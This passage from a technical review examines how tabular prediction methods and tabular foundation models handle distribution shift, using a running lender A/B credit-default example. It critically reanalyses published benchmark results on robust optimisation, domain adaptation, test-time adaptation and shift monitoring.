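The method is designed for conditional shift that affects only some columns. Suppose brokers screen their clients in one of A's regions but are paid for every loan in another, while job status has the same relation to default in both. The broker column fails the invariance test, so the model drops it and avoids the reversed effect at B. But if brokers screen their clients in all of A's regions, the column passes the test. The model then keeps it, and its predictions are off by eight points for every stable applicant at B.

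The method fails under label shift. If the default rate differs between regions while P(x|y) stays the same, then P(y|φ(x)) also differs between regions for every φ, even one that ignores the applicant's features, so no representation can satisfy the condition.

In the comparison described earlier, Nastl and Hardt found that models with only the causal columns were less accurate on the target than models with all the columns, and that restricting the columns did not reduce the fall in accuracy. These results go against the idea that the effect of an outcome's causes should survive changes elsewhere in the system, which makes those causes natural candidates for an invariant set.

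Reddy and colleagues replied that hidden confounders explain the result, because non-causal columns can serve as proxies for them. Another possible reply is that causal models are meant to perform well under arbitrarily large changes to the other columns, and the shifts in these datasets may have been mild. Under the earlier rule, dropping an unstable column helps only if its effect shrinks by more than half or reverses. Neither reply justifies dropping non-causal columns by default, but if the second is right, dropping one that is known to be unstable, like the broker column, may still help.

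### Aligned representations

Alignment methods train a network to give rows from different tables similar representations. They minimise

prediction loss on the source + λ × distance between the distributions of φ(x)

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) measure the distance between domains' representations with a domain classifier, while the rest of the network learns representations that increase the classifier's error. CORAL compares the covariances of the representations, and other versions use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If B's applications are available, the method aligns their representations with those of A's applications. Otherwise, it can align the representations of A's regions with one another.

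Alignment works if the tables differ only in ways that do not matter for the outcome. If B records income in pounds and A in thousands of pounds, matching the averages and spreads removes the difference. But if B's applicants earn less, matching makes them look richer than they are. The method therefore requires P(y|φ(x)) to be the same in both tables after alignment, and covariate shift in the original columns does not ensure this.

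A more basic problem is that giving φ(x) the same distribution at both lenders forces errors when their class shares differ. Suppose 18.3% of A's applicants default and 40% of B's do. Because the distributions match, any classifier that uses φ(x) flags the same share of applicants at each lender. If it flags 18.3%, it could be right about everyone at A, but it must miss defaulters who make up at least 21.7% of B's applicants. Flagging more applicants can reduce the errors at B but adds errors at A, and the two error rates always add up to at least 21.7 percentage points. This is true even if the original columns separate defaulters from repayers perfectly.

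### Results on real tables

Gardner and colleagues tested these methods in TableShift without giving them any target data. They report that robust methods narrowed the shift gap by lowering source accuracy rather than by raising target accuracy. Their averages overstate the narrowing. The averages for ordinary models include the tutoring task, which has by far the largest gap, but those for methods that need groups leave it out because it was impractical to run them on its more than 700 schools. The table averages the published accuracies over the nine tasks on which all the methods ran.

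| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| Plain neural network | 83.5% | 79.5% | 4.0 |
| DRO | 83.3% | 79.4% | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 79.1% | 4.1 |
| CORAL | 82.4% | 77.7% | 4.7 |
| DANN | 81.6% | 76.9% | 4.6 |
| IRM | 80.0% | 74.9% | 5.1 |

On the same tasks, only DRO had a smaller gap between source and target accuracy than the plain network, and only by a tenth of a point. Every robust method had lower average accuracy than the plain network on both source and target.

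Some of the networks seem to have learned nothing useful. On five of the nine tasks, DANN's source and target accuracies match those of always predicting the more common class. A constant representation would produce this result, and it would also align source and target perfectly. A version of group DRO that treats the two classes as groups, and is meant to protect against label shift, did the same on the public insurance task. Its accuracy was 77.6% on source rows and 36.4% on target rows, exactly the shares of people without public insurance.

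These robust methods all used plain neural networks, so weak networks could explain part of their poor results. Gardner and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with three stronger networks on five datasets. Target accuracy was usually similar to or lower than with ordinary training. They suggest that group DRO may mainly help weak models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale in *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, which continues WhyShift. Its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of its settings mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

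Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* gives more detail from an earlier analysis of 10,000 DRO models. Using trees instead of other models made the largest difference to target accuracy, while the effect of the uncertainty set varied by outcome. The worst-case distributions did not match real states. Training boosted trees on one of these distributions improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states but greatly reduced overall target accuracy.

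Namkoong argues that analysts should build the uncertainty set from shifts they have observed instead of choosing one for mathematical convenience. In one test, the set allowed shifts only in the columns that differed most between age groups. Performance depended heavily on which columns the researchers included, so this approach needs good knowledge of the likely shift. Lender A could gain some of this knowledge by comparing its own regions and years.

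### Adapting with target inputs

Once B's applications arrive, A can use B's inputs together with its own loans. SKADA-Bench, by Lalou and colleagues, compares 20 methods that do this without deep networks. It simulates four shifts in data with two columns. In the conditional shift, an unknown function moves the inputs, so the same x means something different in each table. In the subspace shift, the relation between inputs and label changes in the original columns but stays the same along one diagonal direction.

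| Method | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift | Subspace shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 88% | 85% | 66% | 19% |
| Seven reweighting methods | 85–89% | 83–86% | 64–71% | 15–21% |
| Six mapping methods | 71–78% | 57–73% | 76–82% | 2–56% |
| Transfer component analysis | 52% | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Trained on target labels | 92% | 93% | 82% | 98% |

Mapping methods move the source rows to make them resemble the target rows. Under the conditional shift they were designed for, they were almost as accurate as a model trained on target labels, but under covariate and label shift they did worse than no adaptation. Transfer component analysis, which looks for a shared subspace, was the best method under subspace shift and the worst under the other three. So a method that suits one kind of shift can seriously reduce accuracy under another, and B's unlabelled applications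 may not show which kind has occurred.

Reweighting was safer but helped little, even under covariate shift. Lalou and colleagues attribute the small gain to their flexible base model, which could already fit both regions. Reweighting improved a linear model significantly, as the earlier theory of misspecified models suggests.

The benchmark also includes two real tabular datasets. On Mushrooms, the unadapted model was right 72% of the time. The best adaptation method raised this to 85%, but others scored as low as 45%. On Phishing, the unadapted model was right 91% of the time. The best method added one point, and several lost more than five.

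### Choosing settings without target labels

Most of these methods have settings to choose, and B has no outcomes with which to compare them. Circular validation compares them using A's outcomes instead. For each combination of settings, the analyst adapts the model from A to B, predicts B's outcomes, then treats those predictions as real and adapts back from B to A. The score is the share of A's known outcomes that the resulting model predicts correctly. This score can be high even when the predictions for B are wrong. For example, if the method matches A's defaulters with B's repayers, matching them back cancels the error.

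Lalou and colleagues measured the correlation between each score and true target accuracy. It was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for accuracy on reweighted source rows and 0.34 for a score based on artificial mixtures of target rows. The three other scores, including one based on the model's confidence, had correlations of 0.06 or less. Even for the two best scores, a value near 1 could correspond to a true accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%.

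Some methods lost up to 10% of their accuracy when their settings were chosen using such a score instead of target labels. The results in the table above are still slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the score for each method by its average target accuracy on the real datasets. If B can obtain even a few dozen outcomes, it should probably use them to choose the settings.

### Why test-time adaptation from images fails on tables

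Test-time adaptation needs even less than these methods, because it uses the finished model and B's applications but not A's loans. This is useful if A cannot share its customers' records. Many of the methods come from image recognition and work by minimising entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. For a predicted risk p, the entropy is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy of a prediction is 0.67 for a predicted risk of 40%, 0.30 for 9% and zero for 0% or 100%. The method adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this entropy on the target rows.

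Entropy minimisation relies on the cluster assumption, that each class forms a separate group of similar rows. With images, a more confident model is usually a better one, because a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But 40% of applicants with unstable jobs default, so 40% is the correct estimate for each of them. Minimising entropy pushes that estimate towards zero, until the model predicts with certainty that all of them will repay.

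In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of networks trained on home-equity loans and on images of digits. The digits clustered by class, but the loans did not. They attributed this to hidden variables that give similar rows different outcomes. They also tested Tent, a standard entropy method, on a plain network with six TableShift datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recalls, fell on five of them and stayed at 50% on the sixth.

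Other image methods require the model to give the same prediction after a small change to the input. A photograph still shows the same thing after noise is added, but changing an applicant's income or debts may change their credit risk. In *Fully Test-time Adaptation for Tabular Data*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that one such method, CoTTA, lowered a network's score on home-equity loans from 54.4% to 46.4% with the mildest noise they tried, and to 43.1% with the strongest.

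### Correcting class shares during use

AdapTable corrects the model's outputs instead of its parameters, so it also works with boosted trees. It processes B's applications in batches:

1. A small network sets a temperature for each row, which makes its prediction more or less confident. The network uses the original prediction and the differences between the batch and A's column averages.
2. A further adjustment makes the least certain predictions in the batch less confident and the most certain ones more so.
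3. To estimate the class shares, the method divides each row's original probabilities by A's class shares, rescales them and averages over the batch. It blends the result with the estimate from earlier batches.
4. It applies the label-shift correction to the calibrated probabilities, then averages the corrected and uncorrected versions.

The estimate in step 3 tends to be too close to an even split when the classes overlap. The table shows the results of applying steps 3 and 4 to A's model of job status, without the temperatures or the blending with earlier batches.

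| Applicants | True default rate | Estimated default rate | Stable: true risk | Stable: corrected | Unstable: true risk | Unstable: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ones at A, no shift | 18.3% | 43.9% | 9% | 17% | 40% | 55% |
| B, label shift to 40% | 40% | 48.1% | 23% | 19% | 66% | 57% |
| B, covariate shift, 70% unstable | 30.7% | 61.6% | 9% | 25% | 40% | 61% |

Under label shift, the corrected risks are much closer to the truth than the original 9% and 40%. In the other two cases, the original predictions are exactly right, so the correction makes them wrong.

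Balanced accuracy can hide this damage. Among A's new applicants, the correction makes the model predict default for everyone with an unstable job. Accuracy falls from 81.7% to 75.7%, but balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 71.8%. Lowering the cut-off for predicting default from 50% to 30% would have the same effect without any adaptation.

This matters for the published results, which use balanced accuracy and macro F1. On home-equity loans, Kim and colleagues raised a plain network's balanced accuracy from 53.2% to 65.8%. CatBoost's rose from 50.0% to 62.8% on childhood lead exposure and from 65.0% to 74.2% on diabetes, barely changed on home-equity loans, and fell from 80.4% to 79.6% on voting. A score of 50.0% suggests that CatBoost predicted the same class for nearly everyone, so a lower cut-off might have achieved much of the gain on lead exposure. A comparison with a cut-off chosen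 on source data would show how much the target rows contributed.

Kim and colleagues also report that perfect calibration would raise their method's score on the loans from 63.7 to 90.1. But their "perfect" version assigns high confidence to correct predictions and low confidence to wrong ones. That requires knowing the outcomes, so ordinary calibration could not produce the gain.

Zhou and colleagues' method, FTAT, changes the model's parameters. It estimates the class shares from confident predictions only, corrects them with a matrix built from the model's predictions, and adjusts the outputs to match the corrected shares. It then minimises entropy, but gives weight only to rows whose prediction agrees with those of similar rows in the batch. Because the best learning rate varies between datasets, it runs several copies of the model at different rates and averages them.

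The table gives the averages over six TableShift datasets for a plain network.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.5% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Tent | 58.4% | 61.6% | 51.0% |
| CoTTA | 61.6% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FTAT | 66.8% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

FTAT raised accuracy by 4.3 points but balanced accuracy by only 0.4. For one of the two other networks tested, balanced accuracy did not change. This suggests that the method gains accuracy mostly by predicting one class more often, which helps when that class is common in the target, and hardly improves how well the model separates the classes. In an ablation on two datasets, the class-share module mattered more than row weighting.

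FTAT would work poorly with A's model of job status. That model never predicts default, so the correction matrix, like the earlier confusion matrix, has no inverse. Neither method checks whether the change is label shift, so B should run the mixture test described above before using either.

### When the columns differ

These methods generally assume that the source and target have the same columns. They can be run on the shared columns alone, but this changes what their assumptions mean. In the earlier debt example, more of B's stable applicants had high debt, which raised their default rate from 9% to 17%. DRO over the mix of inputs would cover this change if the debt column were available. Without that column, the change is a conditional shift, and the same method still predicts 9%. An uncertainty set that also lets outcomes change can include the 17%, but with the loss of accuracy shown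 above.

Group DRO can still help if one of A's regions has debts like those at B. Invariant methods may work poorly, because if debts differ between A's regions, so does the relation between job status and default. Job status then fails the invariance test, although only the missing debt column makes it unstable. Alignment has a similar weakness, because it can match the distribution of job status at the two lenders but not the debts that go with it.

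Test-time adaptation also loses its main practical advantage when A's model expects a column that B lacks, such as debt. The model cannot run on B's applications until A retrains it on the shared columns or B fills in the missing one. Label shift is the exception to these complications, because if it holds on all the columns, it also holds on the shared ones. B can then correct the class shares of the retrained model using only its unlabeled applications.

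## Tabular foundation models under shift

With a tabular foundation model, lender A does not have to train a model. An analyst gives a pretrained network A's loans with their outcomes (the context) and B's applications (the queries), and the network returns a risk for each application without changing its parameters. Trying different source rows or columns requires only another prediction. But pretraining has already fixed the assumptions built into the network about how the context and the queries are related.

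### Predicting from labelled context rows

Most of these networks are prior-fitted networks (PFNs). To pretrain one, developers generate millions of synthetic tables. For each table they draw a random data-generating process θ, usually a structural causal model, which is a set of equations in which some columns determine others. They sample context rows D and query rows from this process and train the network to predict the query labels. Over many tables, minimising the log-loss brings the network's output close to the posterior predictive distribution, which Nguyen and colleagues write as

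P(y|x, D) = ∫ P(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

This is an average of the predictions of every process in the prior, weighted by how well each one explains the context.

For example, suppose the prior generates synthetic tables that each contain one group of borrowers, whose shared default risk is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. If k of the n context loans default, the best prediction for the next borrower is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 16.7% after one default in 10 loans and 9.1% after 63 defaults in 700. The network learns to make these predictions without being given the formula, because they minimise its loss.

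The formula is correct only if the next borrower has the same risk as the earlier ones. During pretraining this is always true, because the context and the queries come from one θ. If the 700 loans come from A and the next applicant from B, where the risk is 17%, the network still predicts 9.1%. B's other applications don't change this prediction, because the formula depends only on x and D.

### What the assumption means for each shift

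Under covariate shift, a PFN estimates the right quantity, since P(y|x) is the same at both lenders. It is also flexible enough to avoid most of the errors of a straight-line fit. Where A has few loans, the prediction moves towards the average of the prior, which is 50% in the example. Nguyen and colleagues, using theoretical work by Thomas Nagler, argue that if no context row resembles the query, the network gives all of them nearly equal attention, so every distant applicant gets nearly the same prediction. Their argument covers a single attention layer in an extreme limit, but real networks have many layers.

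Under label shift, a PFN's probabilities reflect A's class shares, which an analyst can correct for in the usual way. Under conditional shift, a PFN is wrong in the same way as any other source model. Adding some of B's loans to the context does not fully correct this if no column records the lender, because the network treats all the loans as evidence about one risk. For example, suppose the analyst pools 700 of A's loans to stable applicants, with 63 defaults, and 100 of B's, with 17 defaults. With the small prior, the network predicts a risk of 10.1%, still far from B's 17%. A column for the lender would let the network estimate the two risks separately.

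The context and the queries must also have the same columns. If B lacks the debt column, the analyst can delete it from the context and predict again, which produces the same conditional shift as retraining any other model without debt. If B has an extra column, TabPFN v2 can only discard it, according to *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*.

That study also measured accuracy when columns were missing from the test rows alone, using TabFSBench. The table gives the results for binary tasks.

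| Columns missing | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | XGBoost | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 86.9% | 84.2% | 80.5% |
| 20% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| 60% | 63.5% | 71.4% | 58.1% | 69.8% |

The researchers conclude that TabPFN v2 is unusually vulnerable to missing columns. Their figures only partly support this, because XGBoost lost more accuracy at both levels. They also filled in the missing values and left the context unchanged. Deleting the missing columns from the context would probably work better, and for a PFN it requires almost no extra computation.

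### Tests on shifted tables

The same study tested seven models on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift, each reduced to at most 50,000 rows. CatBoost had an average rank of 2.00 across four performance measures, and XGBoost had 2.25. TabPFN v2 tied with two other neural networks at 4.25, ahead of random forests at 5.00. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost on the datasets with covariate shift than on those with conditional shift, so the study recommends it for small, balanced tables with covariate shift.

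The evidence for the covariate-shift part of this advice is weak. It comes from comparing three covariate-shift datasets with three conditional-shift datasets, so the tasks differ as well as the shifts. Two of the three covariate-shift datasets also use the same Californian income data, with different mixes of ages.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models on three TableShift tasks: home-equity loans, childhood lead exposure and voting. The models were four versions of TabPFN, two versions of TabICL, and one each of Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. They report that ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from source to target, with the largest losses on lead exposure and the smallest on voting. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that some models did slightly better on the target, so the lower end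 of this range is doubtful.

The home-equity result is the least reliable because its source test set has only 278 rows. For an AUC near 0.72, the standard error is about 0.03 even if the two classes are equally common. A gap would have to exceed about 0.06, the largest gap in the study, to stand out from chance. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds does not reduce this sampling error if the test rows stay the same.

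Loza and colleagues also describe the home-equity task as label shift and conclude that Mitra, which lost the most performance on it, is sensitive to changes in class shares. But pure label shift leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so any real fall must have another cause, such as the change in inputs from splitting the loans by estimated risk. Their broader conclusion that label shift matters most also conflicts with their own ranking, in which the largest losses were on the lead-exposure task, which was split by household poverty.

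Their comparison of pretraining data has a more basic error. They report that real-world pretraining raises accuracy but not robustness, but at least four of the five models in their "real-world" group, which consists of four TabPFN models and TabFM, were trained on synthetic data. They themselves describe TabFM as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. Nguyen and colleagues describe TabPFN v2 and v2.5 as trained on synthetic data, and Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, say the same of TabPFN v2 and v3. Mitra's "mixed" prior also contains no real data, since it combines two kinds of synthetic generator. The study therefore cannot show what real data contributes. It also includes no boosted trees, so it cannot show whether foundation models lose more or less than trees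 do under shift.

Kim and colleagues provide a better comparison, which includes several of the newest models. They predicted income in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, training once on data from the same state and once on data from one of the other two. The table shows mean group accuracy, averaged over the same three target states. This measure gives equal weight to each of four groups defined by a person's outcome and one other attribute.

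| Model | Trained in the same state | Trained in another state | Fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 79.13% | 78.15% | 0.98 |
| CatBoost | 78.86% | 77.98% | 0.88 |
| TabPFN-3 | 79.64% | 78.15% | 1.49 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 79.79% | 78.25% | 1.54 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 79.52% | 78.27% | 1.25 |
| TabFM | 79.63% | 78.32% | 1.31 |
| Causilo | 79.47% | 78.23% | 1.24 |

The foundation models were 0.3 to 0.7 points better than XGBoost within a state, but at most 0.2 points better after a transfer to another state. Three pairs of states are too few to establish a general rule, but these results give no sign that newer foundation models are more robust than boosted trees.

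### A column whose meaning reverses

PFNs are trained on synthetic tables built from causal models, so one might expect them to prefer causal columns to misleading ones. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested this in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* by adding an artificial column to four datasets. In the training rows, the column averaged 1 for positive outcomes and 0 for negative ones. In the test rows, the average for positive outcomes was −1, which reversed the column's relationship to the outcome. The table gives accuracy after the reversal.

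| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Adult (income) | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law school | 21% | 56% | 19% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to misleading columns and treat the law-school data as an anomaly, but another explanation fits all four rows. On the heart and bank data, TabPFN was 96% and 99% accurate without the extra column, so the column could add little. On the law-school data, TabPFN relied heavily on the column and was wrong about nearly four people in five. The column did predict the outcome in the context, and the network would not have learned from any pretraining table that such a relation can reverse between context and query. Lender A's broker column would mislead a PFN for the same reason.

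Liu and colleagues also removed 70% of the training rows from certain groups, chosen partly by outcome. Selecting rows by outcome generally changes P(y|x), although they call this covariate shift. On the Adult data, accuracy fell from 86% to 81% for both TabPFN and random forests. On the other three datasets, TabPFN's accuracy fell by one percentage point or less.

### Correcting for class shares

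A PFN does not minimise a loss on the context rows, so an analyst cannot reweight them in the usual way, but can change either the rows or the predictions. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) compares both options for TabPFN-2.5 on 11 datasets. The rarer class made up 5% to 30% of the context but always half of the queries.

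In the experiments, the model was well calibrated when the context was balanced and increasingly biased towards the common class as the context became less balanced. A perfect model would show the same pattern, because the class shares differ between the context and the queries, which is label shift. The remedy that worked best was to move the cut-off from 50% to π₁, the rarer class's share in the context, and the label-shift correction explains why. If the rarer class makes up half of the queries, the correction multiplies its odds by (1 − π₁)/π₁. The corrected probability then exceeds 50% whenever the original one exceeds π₁.

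| Method | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Cut-off at π₁ | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Remove rows of the common class | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Add synthetic rows of the rarer class | 69.1% | 40.7% |
| Repeat rows of the rarer class | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Removing rows worked nearly as well as moving the cut-off, even though it can discard most of the context. With 1,000 rows and a 5% minority class, balancing the classes this way leaves only 100 rows. It also reduces the compute needed for prediction, which grows with the square of the context size. Repeating rows did worse than no correction. McDowell and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the repeated rows too closely.

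For this reason, copying source rows to imitate importance weights is risky. For the original covariate-shift version of lender B, keeping all of A's unstable loans and a random 18% of the stable ones would be a safer way to match B's applicants.

The cut-off of π₁ maximises accuracy only when the queries are split evenly between the two classes. If 18.3% of A's applicants defaulted and 40% of B's do, the best cut-off is 25%. To calculate it, B must first estimate its own default rate, and the methods for doing so require label shift to hold.

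### Fitting the source into a limited context

Context size is another constraint. *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* gives TabPFN's limit as 100,000 cells, counting both context and query rows. With 20 columns and 1,000 applications from B, that leaves room for 4,000 of A's loans. Some newer versions accept more, such as TabPFN-2.5 with 50,000 rows, but a large lender may still have to choose which loans to include.

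Choosing at random is risky, because source rows from a different distribution can cause negative transfer. The study's method, TL-ANDI, often did better than simpler transfer methods in simulations and on two real datasets. It looks for source rows that resemble the test rows and whose outcomes agree with the target. The cost of using source row i to represent test row j is

‖x_j − x_i‖² + λΔ_i²

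where Δ_i is the difference between the average source outcome near x_i and the prediction of a model that has seen only target outcomes. The method then works as follows:

1. Select source rows one at a time, each time taking the row that most reduces the total cost.
2. Replace each selected row's outcome with a weighted average of the outcomes of similar source rows, which reduces noise.
3. Use these rows as the context to predict the labelled target rows, and calculate the errors.
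4. Use the target rows and their errors as a second context to predict a correction for each test row.
5. Compare several versions, and the target-only model, on target rows set aside for the purpose, and keep the best.

Suppose stable applicants default at a rate of 9% at A and 17% at B, unstable applicants have the same risk at both lenders, and job status is coded as 0 or 1. For a stable applicant at B, the penalty for matching to a stable loan from A is 0.0064λ, and the penalty for matching to an unstable loan is 1. If λ is above about 156, the method will represent stable applicants by unstable loans, which have the same risk but a different job status. The result therefore depends on λ, which the method chooses in step 5 using target outcomes.

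Including the target-only model in step 5 protects against negative transfer, but only within the error of the comparison. With 50 loans set aside, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is almost six percentage points. The method also needs target outcomes to estimate Δ, and with only a few, noise would often determine the selection.

### Adapting a small part of the network

Kim and colleagues' own method, DR-TFM, adjusts how a network uses its context. In TabPFN-3, the last step works like a vote. The probability of default is the total attention that the query gives to context loans that defaulted, and the attention on loan i is proportional to

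exp(kᵢ · (u ⊙ s(u)))

Here the vector u represents the query, the vector kᵢ represents loan i, and s(u) rescales each element of u. DR-TFM retrains only the network that computes s, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the total. It clusters the source rows within each class by their internal representations, then applies group DRO to the clusters. A second version uses several subsets of the source data instead of clusters and trains for robustness to mixtures of them.

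In a simulation, two common groups each made up 45% of the context and two rare groups 5% each. The typical query from a rare group placed 23% of its attention on context rows from its own group before adaptation and 56% after. For queries from the common groups, the figure fell from 97% to 64%.

On five real tables, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 79.3%. Adaptation took 24 seconds per result, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning. The gains were smaller on transfers between states, where worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.3% with the first version and to 71.9% with the second. Both versions lowered worst-group accuracy on the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

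The large gains on the five tables may come simply from predicting the rarer class more often. Each group combines an attribute with the outcome, so the worst group usually consists of people in that class, and lowering the cut-off would help them too. McDowell and colleagues, using the same bank-marketing data but much smaller contexts, raised accuracy on the worse class from 37% to 77% by moving the cut-off alone. DR-TFM raised worst-group accuracy from 43% to 80%. The main comparison includes DistPFN, a label-shift correction that helped little, but not TabPFN with a lower cut-off, so it is hard to tell how much the change in attention contributes.

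### Putting shifts into the pretraining

Another approach is to change the synthetic tables used for training. Drift-Resilient TabPFN (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains on tables generated by causal models whose equations change gradually over time. Each row includes a number for its time period, and the network learns to predict later periods from earlier ones.

A network trained on shifts predicts well only if the real shift resembles those in its prior. Suppose that in half of the small prior's synthetic tables the query has the same risk as the context, and in the other half it has a new risk drawn at random. After 63 defaults in 700 loans, the best prediction is halfway between 9.1% and 50%, or about 30%. This is 13 points too high for B's stable applicants, whose true risk is 17%, and 21 points too high if there is no shift.

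Nguyen and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets. On average, it lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 points, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where the shift was harmful. This was a hard test because half the datasets were images or text converted to numbers, and many of the shifts did not occur over time. The results show that the method is not a general remedy for shift, but they are weak evidence of how well it would predict next year's loans from this year's.

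TAFFY, by Li and colleagues, uses several kinds of shift. Starting from one causal model, it creates up to three altered versions of a table. Some versions come from changing the equations for a few columns. Others come from tilted sampling, in which the chance of selecting a row is proportional to exp(τs(x, y)). The score s determines the kind of shift:

- For label shift, s depends only on the class.
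- For covariate shift, s is higher for rows closer to a random point.
- For class-conditional shift, each class has its own random point, and the method keeps the class shares fixed.

Li and colleagues set τ so that the KL divergence from the original table is 0.1. This mild shift would change the split between two classes from 50/50 to about 72/28, or lower the share of A's applicants with stable jobs from 70% to about 49%.

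TAFFY then pools the versions without recording which version each row came from. Each version makes up the same share of the context as of the queries, so there is still no shift between the two. The network learns to use a mixed context, which could help an analyst who pools loans from A and B. But it is not trained to predict for B alone when the context contains only, or mostly, A's loans.

The main results come from ordinary benchmarks without a deliberate shift. TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11, and in an ablation the mixed tables improved its rank from 2.40 to 2.17. Mixing the versions within a table worked better than giving each table only one version. Varied pretraining therefore seems to produce a better general model, but the gain under shift has not been measured.

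### An alarm for failing predictions

Nguyen and colleagues' monitor, CALD, leaves the predictions alone and warns when they may be failing. It needs labelled source rows but no target outcomes:

1. Set aside some labelled source rows, the anchor.
2. Take a batch of 128 source rows and record the model's predictions for them.
3. Adjust the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps so that it fits the anchor but contradicts its own predictions for the batch.
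4. Record the loss on the anchor and restore the original decoder.
5. Do this for 50 source batches, then for a target batch, and raise an alarm if the target's anchor loss is below the lowest 5% of the source values.

If the batch is unlike the anchor, the decoder can change its predictions for the batch and still fit the anchor, so a low loss is a warning sign of shift. The loss stays high when the two are similar, because changing the predictions for the batch makes those for the anchor worse.

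The chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen level and K is the number of source batches. With α = 5% and K = 50, this bound is about 7%. It holds only if the analyst fixes all settings in advance. It therefore does not cover Nguyen and colleagues' main results, because they chose the learning rate for each dataset using data known to be shifted. However, a fixed rate performed similarly on average.

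The guarantee also covers only batches with the same input distribution as the source, so a harmless shift can set off the alarm much more often. The evaluation counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points. Seven of the 14 datasets are ordinary tables, and the table below shows how often CALD raised an alarm on them. The last column gives the results of a simpler test that compares the model's class probabilities on source and target rows.

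| Dataset | Fall in accuracy, points | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | Test on class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hospital readmission | −2.3 | 92% | 100% | 60% |
| Credit default | 2.8 | 100% | 24% | 24% |
| Census income | 3.1 | 2% | 58% | 29% |
| Bank marketing | 4.4 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Heart disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Forest cover type | 83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

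On the first five datasets, where any alarm is false, CALD raised one 58% of the time with TabPFN and 56% with TabICL, compared with 62% for the simpler test. On the heart disease dataset, the simpler test detected the harm more often than CALD did. CALD's advantage over other monitors comes largely from the image and text datasets, so the evidence for using it on a lender's table is weak so far.

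The theory behind the alarm has a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently severe shift, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met this condition. The conflict they measured between fitting the anchor and contradicting the batch was still weaker for shifted batches on nine of the ten, as the theory predicts, so the mechanism seems real even where the proof does not apply.

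CALD is not designed for label shift or conditional shift. If B has the same mix of applicants as A but different default risks, a batch from B looks exactly like one from A, so CALD would raise an alarm at most about 7% of the time.
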